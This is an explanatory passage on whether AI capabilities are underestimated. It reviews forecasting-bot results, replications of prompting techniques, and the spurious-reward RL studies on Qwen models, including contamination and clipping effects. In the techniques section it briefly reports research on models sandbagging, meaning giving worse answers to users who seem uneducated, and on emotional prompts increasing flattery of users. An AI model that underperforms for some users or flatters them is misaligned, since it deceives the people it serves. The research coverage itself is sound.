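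Metaculus combines the forecasts of the best bots into one team forecast and does the same for the professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question in each season. Zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
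| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The first row covers the months in which FiveThirtyNine appeared. According to Metaculus (2026), its own simple GPT-4o bot came fourth among the bots that season, but a team of the best bots still lost clearly to the professionals. A prompt and GPT-4o were therefore enough to compete with other bots at the time.

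By summer 2026 the difference was too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot, down from nine in the spring. Better models explain much of the bots' improvement. In *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus reports that the choice of model mattered most in the first four seasons, and that automatically written prompts failed to raise a weaker model to the level of the best in its experiments. The recent results therefore do not vindicate the 2024 claim, which was about what a prompt could do for GPT-4o.

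A second live test, ForecastBench, compares models with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. In *ForecastBench* (2024), experts outperformed the best model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reported that several systems had likely matched superforecasters by July 2026, some months sooner than the institute had projected. It found the results more consistent with a tie than with the models being better.

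Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes even the tie, because the superforecasters made their forecasts in a single round in 2024 and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with models that later answered different questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that half of the ForecastBench score comes from questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms, where the forecaster receives the current market price. By August, none of the 527 human and machine forecasters had clearly beaten that price. A tie on these questions could partly mean that both sides stayed close to it.

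In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Winning against so many entrants takes some luck, so the team comparison is better evidence. Skilled human forecasters have also changed their minds. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) withdrew his judgement of a year earlier that models could not compete with the best people, though he now works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasting systems.

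Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. Specialised systems do best, and general models are about six months behind. Conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, remain harder for AI. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute thought that AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these, and were preparing a benchmark to measure the difference.

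## Prompts said to unlock better reasoning

FiveThirtyNine used a page-long prompt, but other researchers have reported that adding one sentence is enough to make a language model reason better. If so, anyone who tests the model without that sentence will underestimate it. The best-known report, from 2022, was right about the models of its day. Several others depended on a weak baseline, a lucky choice of wording or, as in the MIT case, feedback that showed when the model's answer was wrong.

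### "Let's think step by step"

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the text it works from. It can therefore use the intermediate results of a calculation if it writes out the steps, but not if it has to give the answer first. Researchers had already got models to write out steps by putting worked examples in the prompt. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, replaced the examples with a single sentence, "Let's think step by step."

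The researchers prompted the model twice for each question. The first prompt contained the question and the new sentence, and the model wrote out its reasoning. The second prompt repeated the first prompt and the reasoning, then ended with words such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", so that the model would give a number that a program could mark. For the baseline, the model had to answer immediately. The main model was text-davinci-002, which OpenAI already offered to customers.

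| Benchmark | Immediate answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic in several steps) | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Joining the last letters of four words | 0.2% | 57.6% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 68.8% | 64.6% |

Google's PaLM improved by a similar amount, from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K. The added sentence was the same for every question, so it could not have contained any answers, and nobody had trained the models further. The capability was hidden, because a tester who asked for immediate answers would have recorded about 10% for a model that could reach 40%.

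The paper's gain on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several unstated steps, was not real. The score rose from 12.7% to 54.8%, but random guessing would get about half of these questions right, so the low baseline suggests a problem with the format of the answers. When the baseline prompt ended with "The answer is", the baseline score rose to 54.3% and the gain disappeared. The same change hardly affected the arithmetic results. Kojima and colleagues reported both versions and stated that their method did not help with commonsense questions.

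### Five techniques tested again

In June 2024, Vaugrante and colleagues tried the sentence on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. They also tested four other techniques: giving the model the role of an expert, adding an emotional appeal such as "This is very important to my career", repeating the question (known as re-reading), and opening the prompt with a biography of a very educated or a very uneducated user. They used the biographies to test the claim that models sandbag, which here means giving worse answers to users who seem uneducated.

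The researchers picked 150 questions by hand from each of five benchmarks, because many of the original questions contained errors. The benchmarks were CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA, ScienceQA, NumGLUE (which tests arithmetic), and a set of cognitive reflection tests (puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong). Each model answered all 750 questions with nothing added to the prompt, and then again with each technique. A program marked the answers it could classify, GPT-4o marked the rest, and the researchers checked the results.

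To compare two prompts they used a chi-squared test, which measures how far the counts of right and wrong answers depart from what one would expect if the prompt made no difference:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The largest benefit of step-by-step prompting on any benchmark was 2.78 points, on NumGLUE, or 25 more correct answers out of 900 (six models answering 150 questions each). A useless prompt would produce a difference at least this large about 18% of the time (χ² = 1.78, p = 0.18). The table shows the results for all models and benchmarks together.

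| Addition to the prompt | Average change in accuracy | p |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instruction | 0 points | 0.80 |
| Expert role | +1 | 0.21 |
| Very educated user | −1 | 0.20 |
| Very uneducated user | −1 | 0.27 |
| Emotional appeal | +1 | 0.74 |

Of the five effects, only the benefit from re-reading replicated, and it was significant on only two of the six models, both versions of Llama 3. Vaugrante and colleagues counted this as a partial replication because the original study had reported that re-reading worked on GPT-3.5, where they found no significant gain.

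The experiment could rule out large effects but not small ones. If a model gets about 80% of the questions right, a comparison over 750 questions has a margin of error of roughly 4 points. The original study of re-reading claimed an average gain of only 2.7 points on OpenAI's models, so a non-significant result on GPT-3.5 is weak evidence against that gain. The chi-squared test also treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, even though the questions were the same. A question-by-question comparison would probably have been more sensitive. Neither problem could hide gains as large as the 30 points on GSM8K and 61 points on MultiArith that the 2022 paper reported for step-by-step prompting.

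### Why the step-by-step gain disappeared

An effect may fail to replicate because it never existed or because newer models do by default what the prompt once made them do. Vaugrante and colleagues suspect the second explanation for step-by-step prompting, and their data support it. Their basic prompt told models to write the final answer after a marker, which left room for reasoning before it. GPT-4o's answers averaged 531 characters without the step-by-step instruction and 931 with it, so the baseline often contained a chain of thought. They object to this explanation that GPT-3.5, which often does not reason unprompted, did not gain significantly either. But two of their five benchmarks were the commonsense sets on which the 2022 paper had found no real benefit, and the largest gain was in arithmetic.

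A better way to distinguish between the explanations is to stop newer models from reasoning and see whether the old gap returns. Sprague, Yin and colleagues did this in *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), using 14 models and 20 datasets. They compared a prompt for step-by-step reasoning with a prompt for an immediate answer. Step-by-step reasoning raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 points on MATH, but made almost no difference on commonsense questions. Written steps therefore still mattered in 2024, but models had begun to produce them without being asked.

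Sprague and colleagues also collected 1,218 comparisons of results with and without a chain of thought from 110 papers. The chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on tasks with symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average score was 56.8% with it and 56.1% without. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, up to 95% of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the response. The 2022 discovery was therefore narrower than "better reasoning" suggests. Sprague and colleagues add that a fair comparison would give both methods equal computation, for instance by combining several immediate answers when no chain of thought is used.

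A model's default behaviour depends on its training. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave three fairly small models GSM8K problems with and without the 2022 sentence. The sentence raised the accuracy of Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, from 83.8% to 86.1%, and that of Qwen2.5 from 88.6% to 90.9%. Llama 3.1, which had no special training in reasoning, improved from 67.3% to 81.4%. In one example, about the water in a mixed drink, Llama first answered 16 litres, worked out the correct answer of 15, and then returned to 16.

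Solved examples, once the best way to get a chain of thought, can now lower a model's score. Mathstral reached at most 74.2% with examples from the dataset, almost 10 points below its result with the question alone, possibly partly because it had to imitate an unfamiliar style. The scoring method can exaggerate such differences. With one example, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% when a program looked for the answer in the dataset's format, and 86.9% when the researchers asked the model to restate its final answer as a number. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) likewise concludes that examples mainly teach strong models how to format an answer. It also finds that a bias in common evaluation software had made prompts without examples look worse than they were.

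A tester who still used the best method of 2022 could therefore miss part of what a newer model can do, and a researcher who used it as a baseline could report a gain just by removing the examples.

### Expert roles

Xu and colleagues, who introduced the expert-role technique in 2023, reported that it "drastically improved" GPT-4's output. They had a language model compare answers written with and without an expert role, and it rated the expert version better 48.5% of the time. Vaugrante and colleagues counted correct answers instead, so their null result does not directly contradict that finding.

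*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) measured how giving a model an expert role affects its accuracy and the marks its answers receive. On MMLU, accuracy was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with a short description of an expert and 66.3% with a long one. On MT-Bench, where a model grades answers out of ten, long descriptions raised marks in five of eight categories, including writing and extracting information from a text, but lowered them in coding, mathematics and the humanities. In one example, the expert version of an email to a supervisor had a subject line and a numbered list of questions, and the mark rose from 7 to 9. Hu and colleagues suggest that roles interfere with recalling facts but affect style and structure, which model graders reward. If so, much of the apparent expertise is presentation, and the original claim is a case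 of reinterpretation.

Zheng, Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *Is "A Helpful Assistant" the Best Role for Large Language Models?*, tested 162 roles on 2,457 MMLU questions and reported that specifying a role improved performance by at least 20% over the bare question. But "friend" and "coworker" tended to do better than occupations, and roles related to the question's subject did no better overall than unrelated ones. If almost any role helps, expertise is a poor explanation for the improvement, and the bare question may have been a bad prompt for the three models they used. A later version, retitled *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, reversed the conclusion, stating in its subtitle that such roles do not improve performance.

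*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable results, from tests of nine models on 27 tasks. Giving a model an expert role helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. General roles, such as an expert in history, had no significant effect on average, but narrower ones, such as an expert in Minoan civilisation, produced significant gains. However, another language model chose each narrow role after reading the question, so the role also hinted at the topic.

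The same researchers gave the models irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, and scores sometimes fell by almost 30 points. For some models, at least one of these details significantly lowered scores in more than half the tasks. Picking the worst of six colours or twelve names will show some harm by chance, but hardly that often. If a favourite colour can change a score, a small gain from an expert role on one benchmark is poor evidence that the role brought out knowledge. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) describes the effects found across the research as varied, and argues that accuracy alone cannot describe them.

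### Emotional appeals and tone

Li and colleagues claimed in 2023 that emotional appeals produced a relative improvement of 115% on difficult tasks. They had tried eleven phrases and emphasised the best one's results. Vaugrante and colleagues averaged the published results over all eleven and got a relative improvement of 4.42% on the difficult tasks and 2.58% across all the benchmarks. A relative improvement of 2.58% would raise a score of 50% to about 51.3%.

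If eleven useless phrases each shifted a score by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would appear to add about 3 points on average. The average effect of emotional appeals was already small in the original data, so, unlike with step-by-step prompting, a small effect in later tests doesn't need to be explained by newer models. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (Patel and Liang, 2026) still reports more accurate answers with positive emotional prompts, along with more flattery of the user.

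Researchers have also disagreed about whether politeness affects accuracy. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) wrote 50 questions in five tones and found that GPT-4o scored 80.8% on the very polite versions and 84.8% on the very rude ones, a difference of two answers. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) tested GPT, Gemini and Llama models on larger sets of questions. The models tended to score slightly worse on very rude prompts, but most differences were not significant, and the effect shrank further when the subjects were combined.

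The same prompt can score differently from one run to the next. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 570 questions, ten times in each tone. The average scores for polite, very polite and sycophantic prompts were all between 88.4% and 88.8%, but single runs with the very polite wording ranged from 87.7% to 89.8%. With only one run per tone, one of them could easily have looked better by chance. Effects on the quality of longer answers may be larger. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and Chhikara (2026) report improvements of up to 11% from politeness, but the pattern differed between languages and models.

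### Asking a model to correct itself

Several papers in 2023 reported large gains from asking a model to review its answer and try again. If a model can find its own mistakes this way, its first answer understates what it can do. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of those experiments had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. As in the MIT program, the model got another try only if its answer was wrong, so the score could not fall.

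Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without the answer key, allowing at most two rounds of review. Without the key, only the model's own review determined whether its answer changed. HotpotQA, in the table, is a set of questions that require combining several facts.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Reviewed, with answer key | Reviewed twice, without answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
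| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

With the answer key, accuracy rose in every case where it had fallen without it. On CommonsenseQA, which offers five options per question, guessing would have done nearly as well as review. GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of the questions wrong at first. Someone who knew which answers were wrong and tried two of the four remaining options at random would correct about half of them, raising accuracy to about 88%, compared with the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached.

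Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the GSM8K questions. When it changed an answer, it more often went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The prompt told the model to find problems with its previous answer, which implies that there are some, and this probably contributed to the sharp drop in accuracy on CommonsenseQA. With more neutral wording, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 91.5% to 90.0% after two rounds, a loss of three questions out of 200. The experiments are therefore better evidence that self-correction did not help than that it always does harm.

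Other gains came from unequal comparisons. In one method, several copies of a model debate the answer. With nine responses per question, debate raised GPT-3.5 from 76.7% to 83.0% on GSM8K, but a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%. Another experiment had a model write text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not make clear that it should use all of them, while the review pointed out the missing ones. Reported coverage rose from 44% to 67% of the concepts. When Huang and colleagues asked for all the concepts at the start, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% on the first attempt and 75.1% after review.

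The finding applies to reasoning without outside help, and does not rule out models improving their answers with feedback. A model that writes a program can run it and use the error messages, and a search engine or calculator can expose a mistake. Real users can get this kind of feedback without an answer key. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) disputes the finding even for reasoning without outside help.

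OpenAI and DeepSeek have since trained the reasoning models o1 and R1, partly through reinforcement learning, to write a chain of thought before every answer, as *Semantic Deception* (2025) explains. Such a model can check a step and start again before it answers, so a test that compares its first answer with a later revision will miss any correction made in the chain of thought. *First Try Matters* (2025) examines how much this checking contributes, and *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a remaining blind spot in language models' self-correction.

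Better self-correction in these models would not show that the 2023 claims were correct, because those claims were about what a prompt could get GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to do without further training. The newer models had further training, which may have given them the ability.

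## Random rewards and the hidden mathematics of Qwen models

An ability that appears after training may have come from the training, which makes it hard to show that the model already had it. In 2025 several research groups seemed to have found a way around this difficulty. They trained language models on a single problem, or rewarded them at random, and scores on mathematics benchmarks still rose by 20 to 40 percentage points. Random rewards give no information about which answers are correct, so the models appeared to have been able to reason better all along.

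Most of the evidence came from Qwen, a family of models that the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download, and especially from Qwen2.5-Math, a version specialised in mathematics.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is one of the main methods behind reasoning models such as R1. It needs questions whose answers a program can check. A common variant, GRPO, repeats these steps hundreds of times:

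1. The model writes several responses to a question, for example eight.
2. A program compares each final answer with the recorded one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
3. The program turns each reward r into an advantage, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, where the mean and standard deviation are those of the eight rewards.
4. It adjusts the model so that tokens in responses with a positive advantage become more likely, and tokens in responses with a negative advantage less likely.

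If two of the eight responses are right, each right one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the rewards don't change the model. Many set-ups add an entropy term, which pushes the model towards more varied output whatever the rewards are.

With random rewards, the program ignores the answer in step 2 and tosses a coin.

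### One example, then no correct answers

In April 2025, Wang, Yang and colleagues reported in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* that they had trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math on one problem, copied 128 times to fill each batch. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems gave the same MATH-500 score.

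Training on a different problem alone, one about finding the wind speed that would put a certain pressure on a sail, worked about as well. The untrained model could already do every step except the last, taking the cube root of 2,048, and more than half of its attempts still ended in the right answer, 12.7. The recorded answer was 12.8, so the program rewarded a slightly wrong answer.

Other runs in the same paper suggest the rewards mattered less than the headline implies. When Wang and colleagues replaced the recorded answer to the sail problem with 929725, the model still reached 64.4%. With the entropy term alone and no rewards, it reached 63.4%, which is 27 of the 38 points gained. On one test problem, the untrained model repeated the word "Highlight" and never gave an answer. Wang and colleagues concluded that much of the gain from some examples, and from the full set of problems, came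 from correcting the output format. They also found a further gain from the sail problem that format did not explain.

Two months later, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math with five kinds of reward: for correct answers, for the answer the untrained model gave most often, for putting any answer in the required box, for particular wrong answers, and at random. All five raised its MATH-500 score substantially. Rewards for correct answers added 29.1 points, and random rewards added 21.4. On Meta's Llama models and OLMo, a family from the Allen Institute for AI with public training data, only informative rewards helped much, and some of the others made the models worse.

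Shao and colleagues took the results as support for the idea that RLVR, at the scale of openly published research, triggers reasoning abilities that a model already has. They identified one candidate ability, writing Python code as part of the reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards, although it could not run the code. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it.

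Using code more often cannot fully explain the improvement. If the model had used code on every question, and its answers with code had been right as often as before training, it would have scored 60.9%. After training with random rewards, it scored 70.8%.

### The untrained model's score

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu re-examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including these two and three others that rewarded a model for its own confidence. They compared each paper's baseline with figures from Alibaba's releases and from standardised tests. Most of the papers had seriously underreported the baseline, and in quite a few cases the untrained model did better than the trained one when tested properly. Likely causes included the wrong answer format, a marking program that missed answers, too short a limit on output, or an unsuitable temperature (the setting that controls how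 random the choice of each token is).

Shao and colleagues reported that the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500. Chandak and colleagues put the score at 64.3%, and two other projects, SimpleRL-Zoo and Absolute Zero, reported 63.6% and 64.8%. The table shows the gains recalculated from the higher baseline.

| What the training rewarded | Score after training | Gain over 49.4% (reported) | Gain over 64.3% (corrected) |
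|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| The model's most common answer | 76.5% | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| Correct answers to one example | 75.4% | 26.0 | 11.1 |
| Particular wrong answers | 73.5% | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Random responses | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Any answer in a box | 63.2% | 13.8 | −1.1 |

The correction removes about half of the gain from correct answers and more than two-thirds of the gain from random rewards. The negative figure for boxed answers is too small to mean much, since an earlier version of the results put that gain at 16.4 points instead of 13.8.

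The corrected column has its own weakness, because it compares a trained model under one protocol with an untrained model under a better one. If the better protocol also raised the trained model's score, the true gain would be larger than the table shows. Chandak and colleagues agreed that it would be better to test both models the same way, but to their knowledge the papers' trained models had not been released. They argued only that a gain is poor evidence of improved reasoning if better test settings alone can produce most of it.

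The Spurious Rewards team soon reported in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that putting meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Alibaba's default prompt, nearly as much as training with random rewards did.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that low baselines can come from the chat template, which adds markers to each message to show who is speaking. The base Qwen models had not been trained on conversations, and their scores fell sharply when testers used the template. Much of the apparent gain from RLVR came from the models getting used to the template. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RLVR mostly just raised the score to what the untrained model had achieved without a template.

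The 64.3% came from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), a study of how fragile such measurements are. The researchers ran nine reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the seed, the number that starts a computer's sequence of random choices. On small benchmarks, scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across runs. AIME 2024, a popular test from an American mathematics competition, has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computers moved them by up to 8. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small.

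They then retested recently published models under the same conditions. For models that had already learned from R1's worked solutions, further reinforcement learning brought little or no statistically significant improvement. Base models such as Qwen2.5-Math did improve, but often still scored below the versions their developers had trained to follow instructions. Many reinforcement-learning gains also shrank on AIME 2025, a newer set of questions. OpenReasoner-Zero was a consistent exception.

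### Finishing a question from a fragment

Random rewards helped Qwen and not Llama, a difference that a low baseline does not explain. Wu and colleagues suspected contamination, meaning that Qwen's training data included the test problems. MATH-500 has long been public, and its problems and solutions are widely copied online.

Each model received the first 60% of a question and continued it. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B received only the first 40%, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", and still completed the question word for word, asking when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then solved it. Given the same words, Llama 3.1 made up a different question. The table gives the share of questions whose missing part each model reproduced exactly from the first 60%.

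| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions. The truncated text left out what the problems asked, so the model must have seen many of the full questions before. When the new LiveMathBench questions were truncated, it answered only 2% correctly.

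Shao and colleagues' results on the two AIME tests fit this account. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 questions. On the 2025 questions, written after the models' training data ended, every type of reward except the one for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, a change of slightly more than one question at most.

Wu and colleagues then repeated the training on problems that no model could have seen. Their program, RandomCalculation, strings together whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes into arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps. They used 700 expressions for training and 300 for testing, with separate experiments on five-step and ten-step expressions. Because the answers have long decimals, an all-or-nothing reward would almost always have been zero. The correct-answer reward instead gave partial credit:

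r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the correct one (the actual formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero). If the correct answer is 100, an answer of 100.4 scores about 0.80.

With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually outperformed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought at most small gains, which faded as the expressions grew from five steps to ten. When the researchers inverted the reward, so that wrong answers earned more, performance collapsed.

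The fragment test is strong evidence that Qwen's training data contained much of MATH-500. The experiment with new problems is weaker evidence that contamination caused the gains, because RandomCalculation also tests different skills from MATH-500. Solving competition problems depends on choosing a good method, while evaluating a ten-step expression mainly requires accurate arithmetic. Random rewards may have failed on RandomCalculation because the model was not good enough at the task, rather than because it had no answers to recall.

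*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorized answers inside the model and identifies layers that seem to switch it from reasoning to recall. But the study treats questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, so it assumes part of its conclusion.

### An algorithm that favours likely answers

Random rewards should have no effect on average, because if every response has the same chance of a reward, no change to the model can raise its expected reward. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used this to test four training algorithms by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset with each. Under RLoo and REBEL, performance rose with correct rewards and stayed flat with random ones. Under GRPO and the related PPO, random rewards changed performance considerably. GRPO improved the model with one seed and harmed it with another.

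They also ran a version of the experiment without language, using a two-armed bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses between two options. Both options gave the same average reward. When trained with GRPO, the program drifted towards whichever option it had been more likely to choose at the start. When trained with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, it did not.

A likely cause is clipping, a safeguard against changing a model too much at once. Let ρ be the new probability of a token divided by its old probability. GRPO stops raising the probability once ρ exceeds 1 + ε, and stops lowering it once ρ falls below 1 − ε. With random rewards, the average push on a token is therefore

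- upwards if ρ < 1 − ε, because only the upward pushes still count,
- zero if ρ lies between the two limits,
- downwards if ρ > 1 + ε.

Wu and colleagues work through the consequences for ε = 0.2. A token with an old probability of 0.5 can cross either limit, at 0.4 or at 0.6, so the algorithm treats rises and falls alike. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the algorithm will sometimes push this token back up but never back down. The same holds for any token that starts above 1/1.2, or about 0.83. Random rewards can therefore make a model more likely to give the answers it already tended to give, which for Qwen on MATH-500 were often right.

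In the original paper, Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future research. In the summary of their February 2026 revision, they say that clipping is why GRPO can amplify habits from earlier training, and that random rewards can give Qwen models large gains that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

The role of clipping remains disputed. According to Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping bias does not explain the gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* instead proposes that a more accurate model produces fewer wrong responses, so random rewards have fewer mistakes to reinforce. It also used training problems from datasets that are not among the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math, and took this as a sign that contamination had not affected them.

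### What the untrained model could already do

The original claim has a reasonable defence. Even against the corrected baseline, random rewards added 6.5 points and training on a single example added 11.1. A model that works out a problem but fails to put the answer in a box was still able to solve it. Recall is also an ability, and in some cases it is the one that matters. Somebody who asks a model for dangerous instructions does not care whether it derives or remembers them. And if a training algorithm only strengthens existing habits, the habits it strengthens must already be in the model.

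This defence justifies calling the ability latent, but not calling it reasoning, because a model that has memorised the solution to a published problem may be unable to solve a new one. Other testers had also already found most of the ability. Several groups had measured about 64% without training anything, and Alibaba's instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math scored above 80% on the full MATH benchmark. The 49.4% came from one poor protocol, and a tester who relied on it would have underestimated the model. That supports the general warning about null results, but testers as a group had overlooked little of the model's ability.

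### When random rewards work

Two later studies tried to separate familiarity with a kind of task from memory of particular questions. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, a paper by a different Wu that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, compared the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B with Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics and logic puzzles. The researchers judged how well a model suited a task by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If c of n recorded attempts are correct, the estimate for one question is

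pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With 4 correct attempts out of 16, pass@8 is 96%, even though a single attempt succeeds only a quarter of the time.

They also repeated the fragment test. On Operation, a set of puzzles that define new mathematical symbols, neither model completed any question exactly, but both had a high pass@k. If random rewards needed contamination to work, they should have failed on Operation.

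| Model and task | Untrained | Random rewards | One example | Correct rewards, all examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8% | 57.5% | 65.2% | 71.0% |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2% | 53.6% | 69.2% | 82.4% |
| Qwen, BBH (mixed reasoning) | 45.2% | 32.7% | 39.9% | 62.7% |
| Qwen, SynLogic (logic puzzles) | 1.5% | 10.2% | 0.8% | 42.6% |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5% | 26.8% | 30.3% | 38.6% |
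| Llama, Operation | 60.4% | 69.2% | 69.2% | 76.0% |

Random rewards nearly doubled Qwen's score on Operation and helped Llama there too, so the effect can occur without leaked questions and in models other than Qwen. On most tasks where pass@k was low, random rewards and single examples had no effect or lowered scores, while correct rewards still raised them. Qwen's rise from 1.5% to 10.2% on SynLogic is an exception. Some of the gain on Operation may again come from formatting, because rewarding Qwen for any boxed answer raised its score there by 10 points.

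A model trained on one logic puzzle improved on puzzles of the same type but not on other types. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem improved performance even in physics, chemistry and biology. Those subjects, unlike newly invented puzzles, are very common in training data, so the findings do not necessarily conflict.

Mao and colleagues studied one model, OLMo 2, at different points in its training. The Allen Institute for AI publishes copies of the model saved during its initial training on general text and during mid-training, when it learns from a selected mixture with more task-focused material. The researchers trained these copies further on newly generated arithmetic word problems, using correct or random rewards.

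| Copy of OLMo 2 | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Early in general training | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| End of general training | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Soon after the start of mid-training | not compared here | 26.8 points |

The problems were new, so recall of leaked answers cannot explain the 26.8-point gain. That gain is the average of eight runs with widely varying results. From a start of 13.5%, four runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, while the others gained little or lost ground. Across twelve copies from mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than 10 points on average.

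To test whether the quality of the responses was responsible, Mao and colleagues gave identical responses with identical random rewards to two neighbouring copies, one from just before mid-training and one from just after it began. The later copy gained more, by 4.5 points against 0.6 with one set of responses and by 13.7 against 2.9 with the other. Something in the model itself therefore mattered, beyond how many correct responses happened to be rewarded. One run took the later copy to 80.0%, but it was the best of the 16 runs behind the 4.5-point average. Choosing that run by its test score introduced information about the right answers that the random rewards did not contain.

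In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, some runs raised the model's accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy never rose above 23%. The model had no problems to learn from, but the instruction may have helped it find a more reliable way of producing answers, and Mao and colleagues allow that it may have learned nothing deeper.

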